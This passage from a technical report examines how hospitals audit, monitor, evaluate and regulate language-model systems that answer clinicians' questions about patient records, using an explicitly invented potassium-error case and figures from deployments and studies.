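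Fox and colleagues got better results by having the model list the facts in the consultation and then look for each one in the note. One prompt of this kind flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of those without one. It still missed the omission when the removed fact was mentioned in passing elsewhere in the note.

To decide which facts matter, Lin and colleagues trained a small model on 5,000 admissions to predict which sentences in the notes doctors would include in a hospital course. For a new summary, the software takes the 100 highest-ranked sentences and asks an LLM which of them the summary does not cover. This takes under 20 seconds and costs at most 13 cents. Two clinicians reviewed up to ten candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and at least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary. Because the model learned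 from what doctors included, the method will tend to miss whatever they usually left out. It is also designed for summaries of hospital stays, whereas what belongs in the answer to a doctor's question depends on the question.

For question answering, software can at least report what the system searched. Jonas's answer could end with "Searched the allergy table and 212 notes since 2021; did not search 147 older notes", so the doctor would know where a missing allergy might be. Omissions are easier to check with text-to-SQL, because a query returns every row that meets its conditions. If a fact is in the tables but not in the results, a condition excluded it, and the software can display that condition. A doctor who saw "Allergies recorded as exactly 'penicillin'" would know that the search could not have found Paul Stone's amoxicillin allergy. A model that reads the whole chart applies no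 written conditions, so software can list the notes it received but not the facts it missed.

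## What must be recorded so that an answer can be audited?

Clinicians miss many errors when they read an answer, so some are found only later, when a colleague notices an inconsistency in the chart. By then the conversation has ended and the record may have changed. An answer is auditable if someone who was not there can reconstruct why the system gave it.

A model's explanation of its answer cannot replace a log of what the system did. An explanation requested afterward is newly generated text, with no guarantee that it matches the computation behind the answer. It can describe a sensible search of the laboratory table even if the model's query went to a different table. Reasoning written before the answer can also omit what influenced the result. Investigators can use either kind of text to decide what to examine, but they have to check it against the queries and data that ordinary software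 logged at the time.

### What the record must hold

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| User, role and patient | Shows whether the user was entitled to the data and had the right chart open |
| The question and the conversation before it | "And yesterday?" makes sense only with the previous question |
| Versions of the model and prompt | Links an error to a change, and finds other answers from the same version |
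| Version of the schema and approved views | A column may have a different meaning by the time of the investigation |
| Every query or interface call, with its time | Shows what the system requested, and which data could have existed by then |
| Identifiers and versions of the rows returned | Shows what the model received |
| The answer exactly as displayed | Separates the system's errors from the reader's |
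| Warnings and refusals | Shows what the user knew about the answer's limits, and links rewordings of a refused question |
| What the user did next | Shows whether the error reached the patient |

The log must record the model version for each request, because one product can use several models. At Stanford, Shah and colleagues built software that chooses a model by the length of the text, so two questions can go to different models. One question can also trigger several model calls at once, for example one for drugs and one for laboratory results. The log must also include the data and dates the user selected, to show what the model never received. The Stanford platform caches data for frequent requests, according to Stanford HAI. With any cache, the log must include both the time of the question and the time the data left the record system.

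Audit logs can easily omit how people use the system. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that high-risk systems need more than logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions, because many serious failures come from how people delegate to a system, oversee it and correct it. For a record query, the log could also show whether the doctor opened the source, reworded the question or placed an order.

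### A wrong potassium value, three weeks later

On 23 March, a pharmacist finds that Anna Berg received a potassium supplement on the evening of 2 March. The doctor's note gives her latest potassium as 3.4, slightly low, and names the question-answering system as the source. The laboratory table shows 3.4 for that morning, but 4.1, a normal value, for 18:40. The system's log has this invented entry:

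| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| User and patient | Dr Roth, ward doctor; patient 101 |
| Question | "Latest potassium?", 2 March, 21:15 |
| Versions | Model 14, prompt 7, schema 31 |
| Query | Potassium results for patient 101, newest first, one row |
| Row returned | Result 88213, version 1: 3.4, taken at 18:40 |
| Answer displayed | "3.4 mmol/L, taken 2 March at 18:40" |
| Next action | Did not open the source; ordered potassium at 21:22 |

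The query is right and the answer matches the row, so the system reported the record correctly. The version number explains the discrepancy. The laboratory had mixed up two samples, and at 22:05 it filed version 2 of result 88213 with the value 4.1.

If the log had held only the question, the query and the answer, the investigator would have rerun the query on 23 March, received 4.1, and probably blamed the model for misreporting it. Other causes would have left different traces:

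| Cause | What the log would show | If that item is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong query | The query sorts oldest first and returns the 06:10 result | Without the query, nobody can tell why the old result came back |
| Late result | The query ran at 21:15, and the 18:40 result reached the database at 21:30 | Without the query's time, the system seems to have overlooked a result |
| Model update | Version 13 sorted newest first, and version 14, installed on 1 March, sorts oldest first | Without the versions, nobody can tell which other answers are suspect |
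| Misreading by the model | The row holds 4.1 and the displayed answer is 3.4 | Without the row's value or version, this looks the same as a later correction |
| Misreading by the doctor | The row and the displayed answer are both 4.1 | Without the displayed answer, the model and the doctor are equally suspect |

Two of these causes can occur together, since an update can introduce a wrong query. An investigator can then search the log for every query from version 14 that sorts oldest first and returns one row, and check those patients' charts for the same error. For a late result, the investigator also needs the time the laboratory filed it, which is in the record system, not the log.

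Even a complete log doesn't show why version 14 sorts the wrong way. The hospital can still correct the prompt, block such queries or return to version 13.

### Why asking the question again may not help

An investigator with a log that records little detail can try to rerun the question, but the answer may differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the error.

Replaying a search may not return the original results, because laboratories correct results, doctors amend notes, and database staff rename columns. HL7's *Resource AuditEvent*, which defines the FHIR format for log entries, nevertheless advises against storing search results, on the grounds that copies would duplicate sensitive data that anyone with access can find again by replaying the search. Replaying the search would not recover Anna's original result, because the laboratory changed it.

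Nightly snapshots of the database would not have helped her either, because the 1 March copy has no 18:40 result and the 2 March copy already has the corrected one. The hospital needs to either record the returned values or keep every version of each row and log the version number.

Models change too, and a company that hosts a model can withdraw an old version. Shah and colleagues rerun the tests for their automated tasks whenever a model is updated or withdrawn. This shows how the new version performs, but it can't recreate an answer from the old one. A hospital that runs an open model on its own servers can keep the exact files. Yuksel (2025) describes a system of this kind at a European university hospital, using Qwen3-235B. The archive also has to include the prompt, the surrounding software and the numerical precision, because precision made a large difference in the Finnish cancer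 study. The ward can use a newer version while investigators keep the old one.

Output can also vary when nothing has changed. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a draft guide to marking data that AI has produced or altered, lists this "non-determinism" among the challenges of AI. Epic's chart summaries, for example, can differ each time a clinician regenerates them. Models often choose among likely tokens partly at random. Turning off this randomness reduces the variation, but small differences in how servers group their calculations can still change a word.

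A correct answer on replay doesn't show that the original answer was correct. If a model gets a question wrong in 1 run out of 50, there is a 67% chance that 20 reruns will all be right (0.98^20). Reruns can help estimate how often an error occurs, but only the stored answer shows what the doctor saw.

### Why a query is easier to audit than a chart

With text-to-SQL, an investigator can rerun the stored query without the model. The query returns the same rows on the same data, except in a few cases. For example, if two results have the same time, a query for one row may return either.

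An investigator can also replay an agent's FHIR requests. But if the agent fetched both of Anna's potassium results and reported the older one, the log doesn't show why.

Suppose that, with whole-chart reading, the software gave the model the laboratory result of 4.1 and a progress note with the morning's value, "K 3.4", and the model answered 3.4. The log can show that both were in the text, but not which one the answer came from. The investigator could delete the note from a copy of the text and rerun the old model on it many times. If the model stops answering 3.4, the note was probably the source. A citation narrows the search, but the model produces it as part of its output, so it may point to a passage that supports the answer but did not lead to it.

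A whole-chart system also has to log far more. The average record in FHIR-AgentBench is roughly 12 megabytes of text. At 1,000 questions a day, storing the full text each time would take about 4.4 terabytes a year. That much storage is cheap, but it creates a privacy risk because a year's log would contain 365,000 copies of patients' charts.

A smaller alternative is to log only the identifier and version of each resource. The same average record has about 9,000 resources, so the list would take under half a megabyte at 50 characters each. It is useful only if the record system keeps old versions. HL7's *Resource Provenance*, in the draft for the next release of FHIR, notes that the standard does not require all systems to track versions. A hospital has to check that its system keeps them before it logs only identifiers. It also has to archive the software that turns the resources into text,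 because the order of the text and where it is split into chunks can affect the answer.

### What FHIR's audit formats cover

FHIR has two formats for this purpose. An AuditEvent records that somebody used data, and a Provenance record describes how a piece of data came to exist. A simplified AuditEvent for Dr Roth's question, if the system had fetched the result over FHIR, could look like this:

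```
{
  "resourceType": "AuditEvent",
  "code": {"text": "search"},
  "action": "E",
  "recorded": "2026-03-02T21:15:03-05:00",
  "patient": {"reference": "Patient/101"},
  "agent": [
    {"who": {"reference": "Practitioner/roth"}, "requestor": true},
    {"who": {"reference": "Device/chart-assistant"}}
  ],
  "source": {"observer": {"reference": "Device/fhir-server"}},
  "entity": [{"query": "R0VUIC9PYnNl..."}]
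}
```

The last line holds the full request in encoded form. E stands for "execute", because the server must run the search to find the data. The two agents are the doctor and the software.

Of these fields, HL7 requires only the kind of event, the time of recording, at least one agent and the system that reported the event. An entry can therefore meet the standard without naming the patient, although HL7 calls naming the patient best practice. If a search returns data about several patients, HL7 recommends one entry for each, so a group question that retrieved data about 44 patients would produce 44 entries. HL7 also expects the application and the server to log the same event separately. If the server logged four requests and the application only three, something is wrong with one of the two logs.

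An AuditEvent has no standard field for the question, the prompt version or the displayed answer. Developers can add them as extra details, but the format may differ between hospitals.

Provenance records fit best when somebody saves an answer, for instance by pasting a summary into a note. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* builds on these records, and its current working version requires a label on every piece of FHIR data that AI has produced or altered. A full Provenance record is optional and can name the AI system and its version, the prompt, the data that the system received and the person who checked the result. The label alone would show a later reader that AI had produced or altered the note, but not which model was used or what data it received. An answer that a doctor reads on screen and never saves falls largely outside this guide, so the hospital's own log has to cover it.

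### What the law requires

In the United States, the rules come from HIPAA, the federal law on the privacy and security of health data. The regulation's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* (eCFR) requires hospitals and their contractors to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that hold electronic health data, but it does not list what to record. HHS (2017), the federal health department, describes audit trails as covering the activity of both users and application processes, which would include a model's calls to the database.

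The same section requires a unique name or number for each user. This matters for text-to-SQL because the software may query the database through one shared account. The database's log then shows that account for every query, and only the question-answering system can identify the doctor.

Examining logs is as important as keeping them, because users report few errors. Yuksel found that feedback fell after the European hospital extended its system from 28 pilot physicians to more than 1,000 users, and concluded that hospitals also need automated monitoring.

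HIPAA also limits how much data a system may use. According to HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, hospitals must take reasonable steps to limit the use and disclosure of health data to the minimum needed for the purpose. The limit doesn't apply when a healthcare provider requests or receives data to treat a patient, but HHS explains that it does apply when a hospital uses data internally for treatment. A hospital can give doctors and nurses access to the whole record if its policies explicitly allow this and justify it.

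A hospital that loads whole charts into a model therefore needs a written policy allowing this for the staff concerned, and a log of their roles. The treatment exception also may not cover sending a chart to an outside company that runs the model, because that company isn't treating the patient. Staff who read the logs to check quality aren't treating the patient either, so the hospital has to limit what they see.

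Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help monitor it in use (Mishcon, *Article 12 Record-Keeping*). The Act lists what a log must contain only for certain biometric systems, so a hospital has to decide for itself what to log for a health record query.

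The duty does not apply yet. Cooley reports that a regulation published on 24 July 2026 extended the deadlines. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for high-risk AI now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Whether a system for querying records counts as high-risk depends on its purpose.

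These rules require little. A log could satisfy both laws and still lack the row version that solved Anna's case. The United States may require even less in future, since the government has proposed removing audit reports from the criteria for certifying record systems.

### Logs are patient data

A question can reveal a diagnosis even without its answer, as in "Is her HIV test back?" A full log also gathers questions about thousands of patients in one place, which makes it an attractive target for a thief or a curious employee. HL7 advises developers to protect stored prompts because they may contain patient data. *Resource AuditEvent*, in the draft of HL7's next release, calls for tight control of access to audit records. It also allows patients to see entries about themselves, with some details masked if privacy requires it.

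No person or program should be able to edit the log, including the software it describes. HL7 notes that servers would not generally accept requests to change or delete audit entries. An agent's account should have no permission to alter the log, so a separate program has to write the entries.

The law gives only partial guidance on how long to keep audit logs. HIPAA requires hospitals to keep compulsory security documentation for six years, under eCFR's *§ 164.316 Policies and procedures and documentation requirements*, but the text does not mention audit logs by name. According to *Record-Keeping*, a compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. That would have been long enough for the potassium inquiry, but a patient may complain years after an injury.

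A hospital that handles 1,000 questions a day and keeps everything for six years would store about 2.2 million conversations. It could instead keep the user, patient, time, query, and row identifiers and versions for the full period, and delete the conversations and displayed answers sooner. An investigator could then still establish which data the system had retrieved, if the record system had kept the old versions, but could no longer tell a misreading by the model from one by the doctor. Once somebody reports an incident, the hospital has to exempt the related entries from deletion until the investigation ends.

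## What have hospitals found after putting such systems to use?

Clinicians at several hospitals now use language models every day to answer questions about patient charts. The hospitals' reports mostly cover systems that read or search the chart, and hardly any cover systems that write SQL. The errors they have counted are mostly in summaries. Looking up one potassium value is easier than summarizing a chart, so these error rates do not apply to single questions, and they are not evidence about text-to-SQL.

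### ChatEHR at Stanford

Fifteen users began testing Stanford's ChatEHR in January 2025, and about 150 had joined by June. In September Stanford offered it to about 7,000 physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. They first had to watch a training video with instructions to verify the answers. By mid-January 2026 ChatEHR had 1,450 users, according to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026).

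Between 9 September and 1 December 2025, ChatEHR produced 23,633 responses. Shah and colleagues checked the 719 summaries in a 10% sample of the conversations. The average summary had 2.33 unsupported claims, of which 0.73 were not in the record and 1.60 contradicted it. Half of the summaries had at most one such claim, so the other half averaged at least 3.7.

To count errors, software cut each summary and the patient's record into short pieces, found the record pieces closest in meaning to each summary piece, and used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether they supported every relevant fact. If the search missed the right passage, a true statement could count as an error. The definition of a contradiction was also broad and included a "probable" diagnosis that became "definite". The same model rated how much harm each summary could do, but the paper gives only the counts.

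Shah and colleagues also had people review the errors in summaries from July 2025, during the pilot. Most errors involved the order of events, numbers such as laboratory values, who had done something, or the plan of care. In one kind of error, the summary described tests for a lung problem as tests for a heart problem.

The other 70% of the responses have no error count. They include most of the answers to direct questions, the use closest to the systems in this report. The only data on their quality are users' ratings, which were positive for 77% of question-answering responses and 67% of summaries. About 5% of users gave any feedback.

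Stanford used MedHELM, a collection of tests covering 121 medical tasks, to help choose its models, but the collection missed many of the tasks that users commonly asked for. Researchers sorted the real queries into 849 kinds of task, and only ten of the twenty most common matched a task in MedHELM. Users can type any question into a chat box, including ones that no benchmark's makers foresaw. When Stanford uses a model for one fixed job, such as checking whether a patient can move to another unit, it can build a test set with known answers. For open questions, it sorts the logs by task, looks for tasks with many complaints and estimates the errors in those. Clinicians agreed with the assigned medical task for 73.5% of the queries in a sample of 100.

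### Epic's inpatient summaries

Epic's Inpatient Insights tool analyses "recent patient data" and highlights important updates, according to Epic's *AI for Clinicians*. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated it across a seven-hospital system in an August 2026 preprint. The figures here come from a summary of that preprint, Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026).

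The researchers collected 706 summaries. They built a detector, an AI agent that split each summary into single facts and checked them. They used 35 summaries to develop and validate it, then ran it on the other 671. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts, or about seven per summary. Yesil Science calls these facts fabricated, which is too strong, because the detector can be wrong. In the validation, physicians agreed with it on 96.95% of 295 facts from five summaries. If the detector is wrong about 3% of facts, the true figure could be anywhere between about 9% and 15%, and five summaries are too few to establish even that error rate.

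The tool used an average of only 5.8% of the available notes, partly by design, because a summary of recent changes does not need every old note. This becomes dangerous if a doctor mistakes the result for a summary of the whole chart. Jonas Falk's childhood reaction to penicillin would probably be in the unused notes, which is one more reason to show on the screen which notes the software searched.

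Clinicians can also regenerate the summary. Of 385 pairs of original and regenerated summaries, 32.7% had identical text and 37.9% had the same meaning. Some differences may be harmless, and a later summary can include new data, but two doctors on the same ward may be working from different accounts of the same patient.

In the survey accompanying the evaluation, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little verification. Such limited checking is a safety concern because the tool's summaries contained about seven flagged facts each. Yesil Science instead reads the 45.9% figure as a sign of distrust, which would be less worrying for safety.

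### What use and ratings reveal

The Brussels hospital that Yuksel describes began with a one-month pilot, in which 28 physicians held 482 conversations with the assistant. After release to the whole hospital, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations in five months. Monthly use fell from about 17 conversations per person in the pilot to about 3 afterwards. The pilot physicians were probably keener than their colleagues, so a hospital should not assume that its pilot group is typical.

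High use is weak evidence of accuracy, because people also keep using a system whose errors they do not notice. User ratings are only slightly better evidence. Gao and colleagues report that 213 people at Duke sent 6,641 queries to Scout between September and December 2025. Users rated 277 of the answers (4.2%) and gave 62.5% of those a 4 or 5 out of 5. If 1% of all the answers were wrong, there would be about 66 wrong answers. If users rated those as often as the others, about three would have a rating, and a user who had not noticed the error might have rated the answer highly.

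Several systems have received similar shares of positive ratings, with about two-thirds for ChatEHR, 62.5% for Scout and 64% in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, where physicians judged 208 summaries from a tool built into the record system. The physicians' comments included complaints about length, missing information and invented or wrong information. A thumbs-down alone does not distinguish a tedious summary from a dangerous one, so a feedback button is more useful if it asks what was wrong. It should be used to report errors, not to measure how often they occur.

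### ChatGPT's link to Epic

In September 2026 OpenAI connected ChatGPT for Healthcare to Epic's records. The connection is read-only, but a wrong answer can still lead a doctor to place an order. Epic pointed out that OpenAI had built the connection with freely available FHIR interfaces, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026). A hospital therefore has to check for itself which parts of its records those interfaces return.

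OpenAI had physicians rate responses for 27 clinical uses. Across 4,363 ratings, the physicians judged an average of 99.1% of responses safe. The lowest figure, for reviewing a patient's medication history and safety, was 97.9% over 284 tasks, or about six unsafe responses. OpenAI was evaluating its own product, and physicians rating a response can miss an omission, just as physicians on a ward do. UCSF Health, a pilot partner, was still testing the connection with its clinical teams when OpenAI announced it.

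### Language models as monitors

A hospital cannot have people check 1,000 answers a day, so an LLM judge is a natural way to monitor the system. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li, et al., 2026) reviewed 134 studies of such judges. In the studies that compared judges with experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied widely between tasks.

Stanford and Duke both adapted their judges from *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), which works like the judge that counted ChatEHR's errors, except that it splits the text into single statements. To test it, 25 clinicians labelled 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 MIMIC-III patients, three to each statement. For summaries written by an LLM, VeriFact matched the clinicians' final label for up to 92.7% of statements. The highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%, and Chung and colleagues conclude that VeriFact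 outperforms the average clinician at this task.

These figures do not show that VeriFact matches the final label more often than an average clinician would. The 92.7% is for whole sentences, on which clinicians agreed with one another 84.7% of the time, while the 88.5% is for smaller claims, on which VeriFact reached 88.8%. VeriFact's figures also measure agreement with the final label, not agreement between clinicians. If two clinicians each independently give the right yes-or-no label 94% of the time, they agree with each other only about 89% of the time. An average clinician would therefore probably match the final label more often than 88.5%, and perhaps as often as VeriFact does.

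The clinicians also disagreed most about the errors. On statements that at least one of them had marked as not supported, agreement was 31–34%, about what a two-to-one split gives, so unanimous verdicts of "not supported" were apparently rare. If three doctors with access to the notes cannot agree that a claim is wrong, there is no firm standard for checking a judge's count of wrong claims. VeriFact also treats everything in the record as true and does not look for omissions.

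Duke compared its judge's verdicts with the hand check of Scout's 187 claims. The judge flagged 17 claims, but 11 of those were supported, and in some cases it had missed evidence that Scout had correctly cited. All 170 claims that it passed were supported, so the error rate among passed claims is probably below about 2%, though 170 claims from five patients are not independent. If the same share of the ChatEHR judge's flags were false alarms, its 2.33 unsupported claims per summary would fall to about 0.8. This is only a rough estimate, because Duke used a different judge model.

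Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, measured what judges miss by planting errors. The study took correct runs of agents that use FHIR on a simulated record, and made 416 copies with one error each, such as a dose ten times too high, a skipped laboratory check or a misreported value. Six open-weight models then judged the correct and faulty runs separately. The table shows how often they flagged a correct run, and how much more often they flagged a faulty run than its correct original, in percentage points:

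| What the judge received | Correct runs flagged | Extra flags when the error left the final answer unchanged | Extra flags when it changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task and the final answer | 54% | −1 | 0 |
| The agent's calls as well | 39% | 46 | 16 |
| The data returned as well | 7% | 81 | 68 |
| The agent's reasoning as well | 6% | 81 | 59 |

A judge that saw only the question and the answer flagged over half of the correct runs and could not tell them from the faulty ones. To monitor answers, a hospital therefore has to give the judge the data that the system retrieved, which requires the same log that an investigator needs. Giving the judge the agent's reasoning did not help overall and made misreported values harder to detect.

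Misreported values were the hardest errors to catch, and they matter most for questions about a record. Judges given the full run caught 49% of them on average. In some cases a judge noted that the value contradicted the record but still passed the run as safe. Fixed rules, which compared the reported value with the returned data among other checks, caught 70%. A hospital should use ordinary software to compare a single value, such as a potassium result, with the returned data. Across all kinds of error, the rules and a majority of the six judges together caught 97%.

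A judge, like the traffic light in the trial of warnings, gives mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs were faulty, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be real. Even so, the judge would save a reviewer a great deal of work. If 10 of 1,000 answers had errors, a judge that caught 85% of them would flag about 34 answers, and a reviewer who checked those would find 8 or 9 of the errors. The reviewer also needs to check a random sample of the answers that the judge passed, to learn what it misses. These figures come from planted errors in a simulator, so each hospital has to measure its own judge on its own answers.

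### Releasing a system in stages

Each kind of test reveals problems that the others cannot, so a hospital can widen access one step at a time. AMIA's *From Flood to Focus* (2026) reports that Inova Health System, which uses Epic's Inpatient Insights, validated it in phases.

| Stage | Who sees the answers | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on past records | Testers | Wrong queries, missed brand names, mixed units |
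| Silent trial | Reviewers who are not treating the patient | Late results, failed connections, unforeseen questions |
| Pilot | A few trained clinicians | Rewording, errors that users overlook, time saved |
| Wider use | All trained staff | Rare errors, slow changes |

Tests on past records take little effort and should come first, but small ones give only a rough estimate of the error rate. Stanford chose ChatEHR's standing instructions by having a physician score 150 responses, 50 for each of three versions. That was enough to pick the best version, but even if all 50 of its responses had been right, its error rate could still have been as high as 6%, or higher because the responses came from only ten patients.

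In a silent trial, the system runs on live records, but nobody treating the patient sees its output. Testing question answering this way requires clinicians to type questions even though they won't see the system's answers. In one design, a clinician types a question, finds the answer in the chart as usual and writes it down, while software stores the system's answer out of sight. A reviewer then compares the two answers and checks the record when they differ, since either the system or the clinician may be wrong.

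Only a trial on the live record shows what the system does with data that is late, missing or about to change. For example, at 21:15 on 2 March, Anna Berg's record gave her potassium as 3.4, which was later corrected to 4.1. A test written from past records in April would count 4.1 as the right answer for that evening. At 30 questions a day, ten days without an error would support an error rate below 1%.

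A pilot can show what clinicians do with the answers, which a silent trial cannot. In a ten-week Stanford pilot, epocrates reports, software emailed draft hospital-course summaries overnight to 11 hospital physicians, who could use, edit or ignore them. Drafts that are easy to ignore are a sensible way to begin. The pilot is also the time to measure the benefit, which a hospital needs to know before it can set a penalty for errors. Stanford's estimate that ChatEHR saves $2.2 million of staff time a year assumes that each query saves 10 minutes, but the average saving in the Scout trial was under 4 minutes per task.

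Success with one task does not guarantee success with another. In two early Stanford pilots, physicians found two-thirds of the summaries for an ear, nose and throat clinic usable, while nurses found only one in eight of the drafts for their shift summaries usable. A hospital should therefore approve each kind of question separately. Questions about doses and allergies can stay in the silent trial while laboratory lookups move to the next stage.

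### Retesting after a change

A new model, a new prompt or a renamed column can invalidate the results of every earlier stage. Gao and colleagues keep a growing set of clinician-checked cases and rerun it whenever they change the model, the prompt or the workflows. Stanford also periodically refetches the data for some of its test patients and compares it with the original copy. This catches faults that a test on stored data would miss, such as a connection that no longer returns one type of note.

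Listing the questions whose answers changed is more informative in such a retest than comparing overall scores. If the old version got 297 of 300 questions right and the new one gets 294, the difference could easily be chance. If 20 answers changed, a reviewer can check all 20 against the record, and one newly missed allergy among them is reason enough to hold back the update, whatever the total score. The hospital should also keep the judge's version fixed while it changes the system. If both change at once, nobody can tell whether the answers got worse or the judge's grading got stricter.

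### When to switch it off

Before release, when nobody depends on the system yet, a hospital should write down the conditions for switching it off. Stanford's leadership approved the wide release after seeing the pilot results, in which summaries averaged 2.49 unsupported claims. Shah and colleagues do not give a figure at which the leadership would have refused.

For the most dangerous errors, one confirmed case is enough reason to turn off all or part of the system. If an answer contains another patient's data, the hospital should turn off the whole system until someone finds the cause, because the fault may affect every chart. After a missed allergy, the hospital could turn off only allergy questions, if the software allows that and can send users to the allergy list instead.

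For ordinary errors, a hospital needs to set the number at which it will switch the system off. Suppose it tolerates an error rate of 1% and reviews 300 random answers a week, so it expects 3 errors. If it sets the limit at 8 errors, a system that stays at 1% will reach that limit by chance in about 1 week in 90. If the true rate rises to 3%, the review has a 68% chance of detecting the rise in the first week and a 90% chance within two. A limit of 5 errors would detect it sooner, but would also stop a system that is still at 1% in nearly one week out of five. Reviewing 300 answers at five minutes each takes 25 hours a week, which the hospital has to include in its budget for the system.

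A drop in how often users check answers could also trigger restrictions. Shah and colleagues warn that users may verify less as they grow used to the system, and recommend tracking how often users open the source documents. If that rate drops from 40% to 10% while the error rate stays the same, more wrong answers will reach patients. The hospital could then require users to open the source before they see an answer about a drug, or return drug questions to the pilot.

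## What do the law and official standards require?

Hospitals can use many record-query systems without regulatory review. The strictest rules apply to medical devices, and whether software counts as one depends largely on the purpose its maker gives it. Those rules usually don't cover a product that only looks up recorded facts, but they can cover one that recommends treatment.

### Four conditions in United States law

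The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some software for clinicians out of the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the guidance in which the US Food and Drug Administration interprets this exemption, lists four conditions. Software must meet all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern such as an ECG trace.
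2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition matters most for a system that answers questions about records. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state who should use it and for which patients, which data it needs, how it works and how well it performed in validation. For each patient, the output should also identify missing or corrupted data. The guidance also warns against information overload, so the facts that matter most to the decision should come first.

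The condition covers only what the software makes possible, regardless of how doctors use it. The FDA notes that some developers may need usability tests, but it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that users must catch. In trials, clinicians missed many errors even with the source in front of them, so a system could meet the condition while its users overlook most of its mistakes.

### What changed in January 2026

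The FDA published a revision of the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January with the version that now applies. Law firms and consultants describe the revision differently, mainly because of how it treats software that gives a single recommendation.

According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), software that gives a specific treatment "output or directive" fails the third condition in both the 2022 and the 2026 guidance. The 2026 guidance adds that the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* calls this a relaxed interpretation of the condition. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes a softer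 stance within the same overall approach. Covington's reading is closer to the text, because such software still fails the condition and is still legally a device, so its maker relies on a policy that the FDA can withdraw.

One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic from a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The agency would not enforce the rules for this software unless it also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection.

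The passages on urgent decisions and automation bias were part of the third condition in 2022, and software for time-critical decisions failed it. They are now part of the fourth, on the reasoning that a clinician in a hurry has no time to review the basis of a recommendation. Urgent tools still don't qualify, because the new exception covers only software that meets the other conditions. The exception can cover software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke, but not software that predicts one within 24 hours.

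### Three answers tested against the guidance

| Output | Probable status | When the FDA would enforce the device rules |
|---|---|---|
| "Latest potassium: 4.1 mmol/L, 2 March, 18:40" | Not a device | If the software worked out the value from the analyser's raw signal |
| A summary of the chart | Not a device, if the doctor can check its basis | If it interpreted scans or ECG traces itself, or served an urgent decision |
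| "Give 500 mg every 12 hours" | A device, but possibly within the exception | If the decision were urgent, or several doses were appropriate |

In the simplest case, an LLM reports a patient's potassium value. The FDA gives a potassium level in an electronic health record as an example of medical information, and it doesn't treat software that only displays such information as decision support. An LLM arguably does more, since it also selects which result is the latest, but the guidance doesn't discuss this step. The program that retrieves the value probably isn't a device, even if it retrieves the wrong result, although the laboratory analyser that measures potassium is.

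It is less clear whether summaries meet these conditions. The guidance lists patient summaries among the functions that can meet the third condition, but its examples are modest, such as software that gathers post-operative instructions to help a clinician prepare discharge papers. An LLM that condenses years of notes does much more. It would also have trouble meeting the fourth condition, because the FDA wants recommendations to be based on inputs that don't omit material information. Epic's inpatient tool used an average of 5.8% of the available notes, so a summary like that would at least have to identify the notes it left out.

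Whether software that gives dosing information counts as a device depends largely on its wording. The FDA's examples of software that is not a device include drug recommendations that follow the approved labelling. A system that showed the labelled doses for each level of kidney function, beside Anna Berg's creatinine of 1.2 and its date, would probably qualify. One that displayed "halve the dose" would be giving a specific treatment output. If that output were based on the creatinine of 2.1 from her January stay, the fourth condition would protect her only if the screen showed the date and the doctor noticed it.

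Users can type all three kinds of question into a chat box, and the FDA can apply the device rules to one function of a product even if its other functions are unregulated. The developer therefore has to decide in advance whether the system will refuse dose questions or meet the device rules for them. The exemption is also limited to software for professionals, so software that gives patients or their carers the same recommendations is a device.

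### AI inside certified record systems

A second set of US rules covers the record systems. Hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, and the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, writes the certification criteria. Its HTI-1 rule (ONC, 2024) added requirements for predictive tools, and compliance became mandatory on 31 December 2024, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC's Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*.

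Under HTI-1, a certified system that offered a predictive tool had to show users 31 facts about it, a set often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what the facts covered, including who built and funded the tool, its known risks, training data and performance, and the plan for monitoring it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. The definition of a predictive tool was broad enough to include many uses of language models, but a plain lookup hardly fits it.

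In December 2025 ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revised seven. Mondaq's *ASTP/ONC's Year-End Moves Mark a Strategic Pivot in Federal Health IT Policy* lists audit reports and multifactor authentication among the criteria proposed for removal.

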